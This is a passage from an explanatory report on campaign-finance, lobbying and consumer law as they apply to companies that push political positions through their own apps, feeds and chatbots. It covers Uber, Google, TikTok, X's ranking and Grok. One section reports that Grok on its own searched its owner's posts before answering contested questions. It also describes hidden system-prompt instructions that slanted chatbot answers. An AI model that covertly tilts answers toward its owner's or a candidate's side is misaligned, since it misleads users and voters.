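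Commenters strongly opposed Google's pilot. The Congressional Research Service's *Campaign Finance Policy and Email Spam* counts more than 2,600 comments, many from people tired of political email, and reports that the commission approved the pilot by four votes to one. One comment, *Comments in Opposition to Advisory Opinion Request 2022-14* (2022), argued that the pilot would be an in-kind contribution to Republicans. Commissioner Ellen Weintraub thought it would be an illegal contribution because Google was offering only political committees a way to avoid the spam filter, which other senders would also want. The commissioners rejected the FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2022-14 Draft B* (2022), which would have prohibited the pilot.

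The technology blog Techdirt's *Federal Election Commission Makes The Right Call Allowing A Dumb Program* reports that commissioners asked Google's lawyer directly whether the company was responding to Republican complaints, and that she avoided the question. Techdirt thought the answer was obviously yes, but agreed with the ruling. Commissioner Dara Lindenbaum said "I don't want to", but voted for the pilot because the precedents supported it.

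Placating angry politicians can be a commercial purpose, since politicians can pass laws that cost a company money. But this purpose is less convincing than Microsoft's, and the FEC did not test it. Five months later, the FEC cited its approval of the pilot as further evidence that the original spam filter had a commercial purpose.

### Is there a commercial exception in the law?

MRC Free Speech America's *The FEC's Blessing of Big Tech Censorship & Election Interference* argues that the FEC invented the commercial exemption. The group, which accuses technology companies of censoring conservatives, points out that an ordinary person who buys advertisements for a candidate must report them. It says the FEC's reasoning would let YouTube run the same advertisement for free without legal consequences.

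The group is right that the Act contains no exception for commercial activity. But the Act defines a contribution by its purpose, so the FEC has to ask why a company acted. The inference that a company with a business reason was not trying to influence the election is weaker, because a company can have both motives.

The FEC has been inconsistent about mixed motives. In a 2012 opinion for AT&T, it said that a vendor's conduct must not reflect "considerations outside of a business relationship", which would seem to rule out even a partly political motive. But Google quoted a 1983 opinion under which an activity needed only to have "specific and significant non-election related aspects", a test that almost anything a large company does would pass.

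Companies can nearly always find a business reason for what they do. While Linda McMahon was running for the Senate, the wrestling company WWE, where she had been chief executive, demanded that a newspaper retract a negative article about her. The FEC concluded that WWE's only aim was to defend its business reputation. That may well be true, but a company trying to help her campaign could have sent the same letter.

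The example of the free YouTube advertisement goes too far, though. Advertising space has a usual price, and a platform that gave it free to one candidate would need a commercial reason. The test is also hard to blame on one party, because Republican commissioners voted for it in both Twitter cases.

In *Supplemental Statement of Reasons*, commissioners Dickerson and Trainor explained why they would want to keep the commercial-purpose test. Platforms make decisions about billions of posts, most of them automatically, so even a fair-minded observer could find apparent bias where there was none. The commissioners argued that an investigation would be either incomplete or extremely invasive, and that companies would fight in court to protect their algorithms. They thought Congress should decide how to regulate moderation, because the FEC has little expertise in it.

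Without a purpose test, any decision that helped one candidate more than another could be a contribution. On the North Carolina figures, Google would have contributed to Democrats, while Microsoft and Yahoo would have contributed to Republicans. Exempting campaign emails from Google's filter would not have solved the problem, since at least one critic considered that a contribution to Republicans. Filtering equal shares of each party's emails would have required Google to sort them by party and deliver emails that users had marked as spam. Even turning the filter off would have helped whichever campaign sent the most email.

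Dickerson and Trainor wrote that a commercial decision need not be politically neutral, but it must not be made for the purpose of "encouraging Americans to vote one way or another".

### A chatbot accused of supporting John Kerry

The closest precedent for the example company dates from 2004, when people who used America Online's instant messenger could chat with SmarterChild, a program that answered questions on any subject. According to the FEC's *Compliance Cases Made Public* (2005), a complainant alleged that the program had urged users to elect John Kerry president and had opposed George W. Bush.

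Conversagent, which owned SmarterChild, replied that it had not programmed the chatbot to support anyone. The chatbot's opinions came from what its users had told it. The FEC found no reason to believe that Conversagent had broken the law, because the chatbot was "bona fide commercial activity".

A company whose chatbot picked up a political slant from its training data could give much the same answer. The example company could not honestly give that answer. Its engineer added an instruction to favor Jones because its executives wanted her to win, which is an electoral purpose even though the chatbot is a commercial product.

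The executives could still argue that most of their users in Jones's state like her, and that people keep paying for a chatbot that agrees with them. If they had research to support this business reason and had made the change because of it, the 2017 app opinion would help them. They could instead say that Jones opposes a tax on AI companies. That reason is also financial, but the company would profit only if she won, so the change's whole purpose would be to influence the election. The FEC has not drawn this distinction explicitly, but without it, any company could defend any campaign spending as an investment in friendlier laws.

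If the company were proved to have given Jones's campaign free subscriptions to influence the election, the subscriptions would be an illegal contribution. Slanted answers that it produced for the same purpose, but without any contact with her campaign, would not be a contribution, though the company might have to report the cost of any that urged people to vote for her.

### Evidence of an electoral purpose

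The FEC would have to infer the company's purpose from what it did and what its executives said. Several kinds of evidence could help:

| Evidence | Points toward an electoral purpose | Points toward a commercial purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Names Jones or her opponent | Applies one written rule to all candidates |
| Timing | Added weeks before the vote and removed afterwards | Adopted before Jones became a candidate |
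| Location | Applies only to users in her state | Applies wherever the product is available |
| Testing | Measures whether users will vote for Jones | Measures complaints, errors and cancellations |
| Treatment of similar candidates | Others with the same record get worse answers | Others with the same record get similar answers |
| Executives' messages | "We need her to win" | "Users are leaving because of these answers" |

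The instruction and the messages about it would be the best evidence, because they record the decision directly. Timing alone is weaker evidence, because companies have good commercial reasons to change how a chatbot handles politics just before an election, when more people ask about it and mistakes attract more attention. An instruction that named one candidate and disappeared the day after the vote would be much harder to explain commercially.

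An owner's public statements could also be misleading. An executive who endorses Jones on television has shown a preference, but employees may have built the chatbot without considering that preference. The endorsement would matter more if the executive had then asked an engineer to change the chatbot's answers.

Almost all of this evidence would be inside the company. Outsiders could ask the chatbot thousands of questions and show that it favored Jones. The North Carolina researchers showed similar unequal treatment in email, but the FEC has held that unequal results do not establish a purpose. The FEC could demand the instruction and the messages only after finding reason to believe that the company had broken the law, and it may refuse to make that finding without the kind of evidence those records contain. Twitter won in Luna's case even though it withheld its logs.

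A leaked copy of the instruction would probably be enough to justify an investigation. The company could then no longer rely, as Google did with its spam filter, on a general statement that it runs its chatbot for profit. It would have to explain why the instruction named Jones.

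## Uber, Google and TikTok: campaigning openly to their own users

The commercial-purpose test is hard to apply because a company's motives are usually hidden. In three well-known cases, however, Uber, Google and TikTok each used their own product to tell users what the company wanted from voters or lawmakers, so people could tell which side it was on without a leaked instruction.

Uber campaigned for a California ballot measure, while Google and TikTok campaigned against bills. None of these campaigns was for a candidate. In the United States, FEC rules cover elections for federal office, state law covers spending on state ballot measures, and lobbying law covers attempts to influence Congress.

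Corporations have more freedom in ballot-measure campaigns than in federal elections. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court held that Massachusetts could not stop corporations from spending on a ballot question. The Court reasoned that a vote on an issue involves no candidate who could later return the favor. A company can therefore work as closely as it likes with a ballot-measure campaign, and the main question is what it has to disclose.

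### Uber's pop-ups for Proposition 22

A California law, AB 5, which took effect in 2020, made it much harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart faced having to give their drivers a minimum wage, sick leave and unemployment insurance. They wrote and financed Proposition 22, a ballot measure that let them keep drivers as contractors. It passed in November 2020 with 58 percent of the vote.

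About a month before the vote on Proposition 22, riders who opened Uber's app in California saw a pop-up warning that if the measure failed, prices and waiting times would probably rise and most drivers would lose their jobs. Riders had to tap "confirm" before they could order a car. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber, Lyft push Prop. 22 message where you can’t escape it* (2020), some thought Uber was making them endorse the measure. Uber said this was the ordinary button for confirming a ride and changed its label to "continue to ride". The pop-up was marked "paid for by Uber" in small gray print.

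Instacart also campaigned by emailing its customers, and DoorDash sent restaurants millions of delivery bags printed with messages supporting the measure, KQED reported.

*The Unstoppable App Campaign*, a student note in the California Law Review, says that more than 1.3 million Californians used Uber for rides and more than a million used it for food delivery. Those figures indicate how many people the pop-up could have reached, not how many saw it. The note argues that app messages were central to the victory, but that is hard to establish because the companies also outspent their opponents by more than 12 to 1 and ran television advertisements almost constantly. A poll shortly before the vote found 39 percent in favor, 36 percent against and 25 percent undecided, so many voters were still open to persuasion by any of these methods.

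### How the messages appeared in state filings

Representatives of Uber and Lyft told the Los Angeles Times that their emails and in-app notifications were not paid advertisements. The companies reported them as non-monetary contributions, California's term for in-kind contributions, to the Yes on 22 committee. The reported totals through October 6, 2020, were:

| Company | Non-monetary contributions |
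|---|---|
| Uber | About $3.5 million |
| Postmates | About $1.4 million |
| Lyft | About $1 million |
| DoorDash | $209,558 |
| Instacart | $122,793 |

These add up to about $6.2 million. By October 14, the committee had reported $188.9 million in contributions, according to the California Secretary of State.

Uber reported a "consumer email list" worth $693,000 on September 17, and $135,000 of employee time for July and August. Transparency USA's *Contribution Details*, a copy of one filing entry, records another consumer list worth $756,000 on September 25. None of these three entries is a charge for displaying the pop-up, and none includes how many people Uber contacted or what it told them.

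A customer list is easier to value than a pop-up because campaigns buy lists. The Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces California's campaign-finance law, tells ballot-measure committees to count donated goods at fair market value. If Uber's September 17 list covered all 1.3 million riders, it was worth about 53 cents per person. At that price, a company would pass the FEC's $250 threshold after contacting about 470 people, rather than the 25,000 it would take at one cent each.

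California's rule on staff time is more lenient. Under state guidance reprinted in the *Candidate Handbook Special Municipal Election April 15, 2025*, a business must report an employee's campaign work only if it takes up more than 10 percent of their paid time in a calendar month. An engineer who spent two of 21 working days on a political pop-up would be just under the limit.

In August 2020, opponents of Proposition 22 complained to the commission about emails in which Uber and Lyft invited customers to "learn more" about the measure. The companies had sent the emails after a judge ordered them to treat their drivers as employees. Steven Lucas, the Yes on 22 campaign's lawyer, told CalMatters (2020) that the companies had reasons independent of the campaign for sending the emails, but had reported them anyway "out of an abundance of caution."

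The companies risked little by being cautious, because companies may contribute any amount to a ballot measure. A company that reported the same help to a federal candidate as a contribution would be admitting to a violation, so it would have a strong incentive to insist that it acted for business reasons.

### Small fines for missing labels

California requires labels on some messages that would not need them under FEC rules. State law defines an advertisement as a "general or public communication" that a committee authorizes and pays for to support or oppose a candidate or ballot measure. The committee does not have to buy space from someone else. A donor becomes a committee by giving $10,000 in a year, and an independent spender becomes one by spending $1,000. Uber had exceeded both thresholds many times over before it showed riders a pop-up. A company whose only campaign activity was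 sending independent messages at one cent each could send 100,000 before reaching the $1,000 threshold.

The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Stipulation, Decision and Order* fined Uber $545: $192 for an email without the words "Ad paid for by" and $353 for an electronic advertisement with a missing or incorrect "Who funded this ad?" link. The order does not identify the advertisement, so it is unclear whether it was the pop-up. The order does not name Proposition 22 either, but it has a 2020 case number and lists Lucas as Uber's lawyer, so it very probably concerns that campaign. The commission also proposed to fine Lyft $3,371 for emails, texts and automated calls with missing or incorrect disclosures, according to Vice's *Lyft Is Getting a Slap on the Wrist for Misleading Prop 22*.

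The formula in Uber's order helps explain why the fines were so low. Each penalty was a base amount plus 1 percent of the cost of buying the advertisement. If a company shows a message in its own app and buys no advertising, the second part is zero, no matter how many people see the message.

### The drivers' lawsuit

Uber campaigned more insistently to its drivers, who had to use its app to get work. Two drivers, Valdez and Hector Castellanos, sued Uber on October 22, 2020. They alleged that the first screen drivers saw after logging on was sometimes a message urging them to vote yes, which they had to click through before accepting rides. Similar messages often appeared when they logged off. Castellanos told KQED that he saw the pop-up 25 or 30 times a day. Uber said it should have appeared only once, when a driver went offline. The company told Vice that it had toned down the drivers'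 messages on October 7 and later stopped the pop-ups for customers.

The drivers and two nonprofit groups sued under California's Labor Code rather than campaign-finance law. Two sections of the code forbid employers to control their employees' politics or to influence their politics by threatening their jobs. Uber was surveying drivers about the measure, and the plaintiffs argued that drivers would fear retaliation if they said they opposed it. They asked the court to immediately order Uber to stop the "coercive" messages and tell drivers that they were free to vote no.

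Judge Richard Ulmer refused six days later. In its order, the San Francisco Superior Court (2020) gave several reasons:

- The messages had begun in August, and the plaintiffs had not explained why they waited until the last days of the campaign.
- They had not identified any driver whom Uber had punished. Castellanos himself had clicked "OK" instead of "Yes on Prop 22".
- Stopping the messages would restrain political speech in advance, which courts almost never allow, even if the speech is false.
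- Making Uber publish the plaintiffs' message would compel political speech, which would need an even stronger justification.

Ulmer also thought the drivers were unlikely to win at trial. He ruled only on whether to stop the messages before the vote, based on limited evidence, and did not finally settle whether an employer may put political messages in an app that its workers have to use.

US courts would probably strike down a law against all such messages. The California Law Review note compares Uber's pop-up to the inserts in *Consolidated Edison v. Public Service Commission* (1980). New York's electricity company had put leaflets praising nuclear power in its customers' bills, and the state's utility regulator banned inserts on controversial issues, arguing that customers were a captive audience. The Supreme Court struck down the ban. Uber's riders were more captive in one respect, since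 they had to tap a button before they could get a car, but that probably wouldn't change the result.

### Google's homepage link in Brazil

In 2023, Brazil's lower house was preparing to vote on Bill 2630, usually called the "fake news bill", which would regulate online platforms. On April 30, according to iNFOnews, Google put a message on its Brazilian homepage linking to an article against the bill by its public policy staff. The message first read "The fake news bill could make your internet worse", according to The Brazilian Report. Google later changed it to a warning that the bill could increase confusion about what is true.

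*Brazil*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that studies multinational companies, says that millions of people saw the homepage message on May 1, the day before the scheduled vote. Google was also paying for advertisements against the bill on Spotify and Meta's platforms, but it did not have to pay for the space on its own homepage.

The National Consumer Secretariat (Senacon), part of Brazil's Justice Ministry, intervened on May 2. In its order, Senacon (2023) accepted that companies may speak about laws that affect them. It objected that Google, which normally marks paid results as sponsored, had not marked its own message. Brazil's consumer code requires advertising to be easy to recognize as advertising, and Senacon applied that rule without asking whether anyone had paid for the space.

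Senacon also said that if the link was an editorial, Google would be acting as a media company and would have to follow the constitutional rules for Brazilian media. In the United States, by contrast, the press exemption frees press outlets from campaign-finance duties.

The order required Google to do the following:

- Label its own advertising and tell users about conflicts of interest.
- Disclose any interference with search results about the bill.
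- Stop favoring its own position or suppressing opposing ones in its services without telling users that it had taken an editorial position.
- Publish a counter-advertisement within two hours, explaining its commercial interest in the bill.

If Google disobeyed, it would owe one million reais (about $200,000) per hour, which would exceed Uber's $545 fine within ten seconds.

The labeling demand is the easiest part to defend. Anyone who followed the link reached Google's own article, so the sponsor was not completely hidden, but people who read only the homepage might have taken the sentence for neutral information. The demand for a counter-advertisement goes further, because it would have made the company publish the government's account of Google's motives. The counter-advertisement resembles the notice that Judge Ulmer refused to impose on Uber.

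The Brazilian Report says Google took the link down. Senacon opened an administrative case and gave the company 20 days to answer. *Brazil*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation, still lists the case as under investigation, with no step after May 2, 2023. It is therefore unclear whether Senacon's reading of the consumer code would hold up if Google fully defended itself.

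### TikTok's calls to Congress

On March 7, 2024, a House committee was due to vote on a bill to ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. That morning, TikTok sent some users a notification urging them to "Speak up against a TikTok shutdown", according to CBS News' *TikTok told users to contact their representatives*. The notification led to a page that asked for their zip code and gave a direct link to call their representative. In one message, which the House China Select Committee (2024) quoted in a letter to TikTok's chief executive, TikTok told users that Congress was planning a "total ban" and asked them to demand a no vote.

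Some users said they had to call or restart the app to get past the message. Platformer's *A new TikTok ban gains steam* reported that TikTok said they could close it. The number of people who received the message is not public. It referred to 170 million American users, but MediaPost's *TikTok Users Recruited To Influence U.S. Bill That Could Ban App* cites a Politico report that the alerts went to users in states with a representative on the committee handling the bill.

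Calls flooded congressional offices, and the committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day. Congress passed a version of it in April. Some lawmakers took the calls as evidence of the power that worried them. Senator Thom Tillis, who reported a threatening call to the police, told Fortune (2024) that it showed the "enormous influence social media platforms have on young people".

Uber had more success with this tactic in 2015, when New York City considered limiting the number of Uber drivers. The company added an app feature named after Mayor Bill de Blasio that showed either no cars or 25-minute waits and prompted users to email him. His administration soon dropped the plan.

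Federal lobbying law mostly does not cover such appeals. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organizations that employ lobbyists to register and to file quarterly reports of their lobbying expenses. It defines lobbying as contact with officials, such as a meeting with a senator's staff, and the work that supports those contacts. A message a company distributes to the public is not a contact with an official. The Act also did not cover the calls TikTok's users made to Congress, because the callers were constituents, not paid lobbyists.

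TikTok would have had to report what it spent on its own lobbyists, but generally not the cost of the notifications. The Act lets companies calculate their expenses under the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes attempts to influence the public about legislation. Even then, the report gives only a quarterly total, which doesn't list the cost of notifications separately, and sending one costs very little. California's *AB 1217*, a bill from the 2019–2020 session, proposed disclosures for "issue lobbying communications".

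The lawmakers who complained about TikTok therefore turned to other laws. In May, the leaders of the House China Select Committee (2024) asked the Federal Trade Commission to examine whether the pop-ups had deceived users or illegally collected personal information from children. Some callers had apparently been under 13. These laws apply regardless of what a message costs, but they would not cover an accurate message sent only to adults.

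### What regulators can require when nobody bought the message

Suppose the example company campaigns openly by having its chatbot tell users, under the company's name, to vote for Jones, reject a California ballot measure that would tax AI companies, or call Congress about an AI bill.

| | Vote for Jones | Reject the ballot measure | Call Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the company plan the message with allies? | With her campaign, apparently yes, if the message stays in the company's own product | Yes | Yes |
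| Must the message have a label? | No | Probably, if the company is a committee | No, under lobbying law |
| Must the company report its value? | Probably, if countable costs exceed $250 | Yes, if the company is a committee | Usually not |

Even the California column is uncertain for a chatbot. Uber showed its riders the same pop-up, which is plainly a general communication. A chatbot writes a different answer for each user, so the company running it could argue that a private conversation is not a "general or public communication". That argument would be weaker if every answer followed the same instruction.

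A label is the simplest remedy, because a regulator can require one without knowing what a message cost. "Paid for by Uber" was informative even though Uber had bought no ad space. For a chatbot, wording such as "This is the company's own political position" would be more accurate.

Reporting is harder, because a regulator has to choose a price for the message. If each of Uber's 1.3 million riders saw the pop-up five times, those views would be worth $325,000 at the $50 per thousand that Chen and colleagues assumed for YouTube advertisements. Displaying it probably cost Uber a tiny fraction of that. A regulator could avoid choosing a price by asking for the text, the dates and the number of people who saw the message, all of which a company can take from its own records.

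Both remedies require a known sponsor. In 2023, the Fair Political Practices Commission closed *In the Matter of Unknown Text Message Ad*, an investigation into a text message opposing Proposition 22 that allegedly lacked the required disclosure. Three years after the vote, investigators still could not determine who was responsible for the message.

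## X's ranking and Grok's answers: influence that users cannot see

Uber told its riders what it wanted. A platform's owner can also favor a side without telling users, by changing the order in which they see posts or the instructions that a chatbot follows. Critics have accused Elon Musk of doing both, through X's ranking system and through Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI. Outside researchers have measured political tilts in both products, but it is much harder to find out whether anyone intended them.

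### The jump in Musk's views

Musk endorsed Donald Trump on July 13, 2024, shortly after a gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally. Two Australian media researchers, Graham and Andrejevic (2024), examined whether X then began showing Musk's posts to more people. They collected engagement figures from January 1 to October 25 for Musk and other prominent political figures, including Tucker Carlson, Donald Trump Jr., Bernie Sanders and Kamala Harris.

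They first looked for a structural break, a date on which a series of numbers shifts to a new level. As Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, explains, they used a method called CUSUM, which keeps a running total of how far each value lies above or below the average. Ordinary ups and downs mostly cancel out, so a total that starts climbing steadily suggests that something has changed. The break in Musk's figures coincided with the endorsement. The researchers then compared Musk's gains after that date with the other accounts' gains, to allow for a general rise in political interest:

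| | Musk's posts | Other political accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% |

A second comparison, of five Republican and five Democratic accounts, was less striking. Republican accounts had more views before July and gained about 952,300 more afterwards, but the researchers found no significant difference between the parties in retweets.

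A change in X's ranking would explain Musk's jump, but so would greater public interest in Musk. The comparison accounts control for general interest in politics, but not for interest in a billionaire who had taken sides within hours of an assassination attempt, two days before the Republican convention.

On these percentages, likes per view rose by about 20 percent for Musk's posts. They should have fallen if X had simply pushed his posts at people who didn't care about them. But likes per view rose by about 46 percent for the other accounts, and Musk's smaller rise would make sense if some of his new viewers had not been looking for him.

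After Musk bought X, the company restricted researchers' access to its data, so Graham and Andrejevic could not be sure that they had every post. They acknowledged that only someone inside the company could know whether it had changed the ranking. Part of their suspicion comes from an episode in 2023, when Musk reportedly had about 80 engineers increase the reach of his posts after President Biden's Super Bowl post outperformed his.

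### What new accounts saw

*Elon Musk's tweets about politics appear in X users' feeds* (Hays, 2024) describes a test that Fortune ran with 12 new X accounts, whose stated interests ranged from fashion to sports. None of them followed Musk or engaged with his posts. For five days in late October 2024, Fortune scrolled through 60 to 100 posts a day on each account.

Musk's posts appeared in about 90 percent of the sessions, and in two-thirds of sessions one was among the first three posts. Between 55 and 82 percent of the political posts in the feeds were obviously for Trump or against Harris. Fortune logged roughly 4,500 posts, of which 46 were obviously for Harris. One account began to receive more than twice as many of Musk's posts after its user clicked "not interested in Elon Musk".

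Two former Twitter employees told Hays that an unmodified ranking system would not do this, and one considered "a manual override" almost certain. They were apparently inferring this from the results, since neither described seeing an override. A system with no information about a new user might also fall back on popular accounts, and Musk had more followers than anyone else on X. Popularity does not easily explain why Musk's posts became more frequent after a user rejected them, but that happened on only one account.

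### Experiments with X's ranking

X has two feeds. "For You" selects and orders posts by algorithm, while "Following" has traditionally shown posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Researchers can measure the ranking's effects by comparing the two.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American users to stay on one feed or the other for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They assigned the feeds at random, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed moved to the right on several questions:

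- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize, such as immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable.
- They were 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

Their party loyalty did not change. Political views also did not change significantly among people who switched the ranking off. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after they switch it off. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed had about 20 percent more conservative posts, about 3 percent more liberal posts, and 58 percent fewer posts from news organizations.

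These effects could matter in a close election, but the experiment does not show that Musk ordered them. It ended about ten months before he endorsed Trump. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) summarizes an earlier experiment in which Twitter and outside academics kept about 2 million users on a chronological feed. That experiment found that the ranking favored right-leaning politicians and news sources years before Musk owned the company.

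A later test, reported in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026), used 1,120 X accounts from November 5 to 28, 2024, the weeks just after Trump's victory. An AI system chose which posts each account liked and whom it followed, according to a fixed personality that the researchers based on census and survey data. The ranked feed showed both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts more right-leaning posts than the chronological feed did, and it showed right-leaning accounts fewer left-leaning posts. Because the researchers had no comparable accounts from before the endorsement, they could not tell whether X had changed anything in July.

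The newest experiment suggests a cause that requires no political motive. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the ranking system treats outrage as a sign of interest. A Democrat who keeps arguing with pro-Trump posts may therefore receive more of them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) attributes the mismatch between what users value and what they see to conflicts within engagement. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) adds that Democrats saw more infuriating posts than other users, for reasons that remain unclear. Engagement explains Fortune's results less well, since ten of its 12 accounts had not engaged with any political posts.

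Someone who deliberately changed the ranking could affect users quickly. In another experiment, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, researchers used a browser extension to reorder people's X feeds. People who saw more hostile political posts felt angrier and sadder, whichever party they supported.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok's political changes are better documented than X's because xAI made some of them in writing. A chatbot's owner can give it a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that applies to every conversation and that users normally do not see.

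In February 2025, Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee who had worked at OpenAI had changed the prompt without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). In May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, even in answer to unrelated questions. xAI again blamed an unauthorized change by an employee and promised to publish Grok's system prompts.

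xAI did not blame a rogue employee for the changes in July. Musk had criticized Grok for "parroting legacy media", and xAI revised the prompt to warn that media sources could be biased. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then answered one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation.

The New York Times put the same political questions to successive versions of Grok, and The Decoder summarized the results. On July 8, Grok answered that there are "potentially infinite" genders. On July 11, xAI instructed it not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and Grok then called the same idea "subjective fluff" and gave the number as two. On July 15, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers.

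xAI also offered businesses a version of Grok without these editorial instructions. It answered the same questions much more neutrally, about as The Decoder would expect from ChatGPT or Gemini. That is strong evidence that xAI's instructions caused the slant. It is weaker evidence that xAI wanted to influence an election. A company might want a conservative chatbot because its owner is tired of the alternative, or because it hopes to attract conservative customers. The answer about Democrats also named no candidate, so it probably would not count as express advocacy.

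A chatbot can favor its owner's opinions without being instructed to. When users asked Grok 4 about controversial subjects in July 2025, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. The Decoder found no instruction to do this in the published prompt. The programmer Simon Willison thought the model had probably connected the fact that xAI built it with the fact that Musk owns xAI. Willison (2025) recorded that xAI then added an instruction for Grok to give its own reasoned answer instead of relying on the views of Musk or the company.

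### Chatbots and the 2026 midterms

A research group called Convovo tested xAI's Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on October 21, 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections. It asked each model three times whom to vote for in each of 479 congressional and governors' races, and told it to name one candidate without hedging. The models could search the web. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, gives the results:

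| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Another candidate | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |

Among answers that chose a major-party candidate, GPT picked the Democrat 97 percent of the time and Grok picked the Republican 92 percent of the time. These percentages exaggerate how far apart the models are, because a model with only a slight lean toward one party's candidate in every race would still choose that party every time.

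Whether the models answered also depended heavily on the setup. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates by name and party, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Convovo had run its tests through the companies' programming interfaces, whereas the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the original question.

None of this shows that xAI told Grok to support Republicans. Convovo found that each request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens (fragments of words) that it could not read or remove. These might include political instructions, or only routine ones. GPT's choices were even more lopsided, and Convovo found no instruction from OpenAI to support Democrats.

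Princeton researchers examined what ordinary ChatGPT users saw in the last four days of the campaign (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). In the study, 160 people in five states asked the same questions through their own accounts, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models rated the slant of each answer without being shown which setting had produced it.

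Memory moved answers toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant shift. The answers differed mainly in emphasis. When asked how to vote, ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers. The shift looks more like an effect of personalization than a campaign, since an owner who wanted one party to win would presumably not slant its chatbot toward each user's own party.

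Other tests found many plain errors. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that 12 percent of answers about voting could have seriously misled people. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete information 89 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for Grok 4.3. A wrong deadline can keep someone from voting, but it helps a particular candidate only if it misleads one side's supporters more than the other's.

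### Political lean in other companies' models

Grok is one of many AI models with a political lean. Researchers showed more than 10,000 Americans the answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people thought nearly all the answers leaned left, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived this slant, though Democrats thought it was smaller.

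Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that the same researchers found people rated Grok the most left-wing of the models released by late summer 2025. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, a software vendor's test of four models, placed all of them left of center, with Grok and Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral. In a May 2026 study by the company Forum AI, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT leaned left and Grok leaned right, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. These studies used different questions and different versions of Grok, and xAI changed Grok's instructions several times, so there may be no single correct answer about which way Grok leans.

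The think tank Brookings tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had shifted noticeably as politics in Washington changed. A shift over time is more informative than a lean measured on one date. A steady lean could come from a model's training text or from the people who rated its answers during training. A sudden shift in one company's product suggests that the company changed something, although a routine update could also cause one.

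Search results can also give a model's answers a political lean. During Japan's February 2026 election, Miyazaki and Hall gave five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI profiles of invented voters and asked which party each voter should support. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters. Three competing American companies are unlikely to have all chosen to favor that party, and Stanford FSI reports that the researchers traced the pattern to the information the models could find online.

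A model's sources do not fully determine its recommendations. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced the sources that five models used for questions about the 2026 Senate races. Grok relied heavily on the New York Times, which is not known for endorsing Republicans.

### How legal experts sorted the possibilities

Before the 2024 election, the online law journal Just Security asked experts on privacy, campaign finance and elections how an owner could use a platform to help a candidate. Just Security's *Musk, X, and Trump 2024* sorted the possibilities into three groups:

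| Potentially illegal | Uncertain | Probably legal |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper advertising for favored campaigns | Ranking posts or trending topics to favor a candidate | Enforcing content rules selectively |
| Encouraging political violence | Letting helpful disinformation spread | Giving a campaign better access to user data |
| Interfering with voting | Giving one campaign extra staff help or early access to features | Sending political emails and notifications |
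| | | Slanting search results or AI answers |

Adav Noti of the Campaign Legal Center said that a judge might treat a manipulated ranking as a contribution to a campaign, and called it "at minimum a gray area". A court might instead protect the ranking as the platform's own speech. Discounted advertising is a clearer case of a contribution because advertising has a usual price.

Ranking falls between those two examples. X orders posts as an editor might, but it also sells higher positions to advertisers. If X moved a candidate's posts up the feed for free after talking with the campaign, a regulator could compare the boost with what X charges to promote posts. Without contact with the campaign, the boost would generally not be a contribution. Even with contact, X could say it was showing people posts they wanted to read, and the FEC's commercial-purpose test would make that claim hard to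 disprove.

The experts called slanted AI answers probably legal because federal law barely regulates them. A slanted answer may persuade a voter more than a reordered feed does, so this classification is a poor guide to influence. The classification also predates the FEC's 2025 decision on the Musk–Trump livestream, which made it harder to treat anything on a company's own platform as a coordinated communication.

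### Why spending records miss these changes

*Wie sich Elon Musk in beide Knie schoss* (Reuter, 2026) puts Musk's support for campaigns in the 2026 midterms at nearly $500 million and argues that it backfired. Such donations appear in political committees' filings, but X's ranking does not. In 2024, Musk's America PAC spent only 4 percent of its social media advertising money on X, and Hays suggests that the committee had little need to buy exposure there because Musk could provide it for free.

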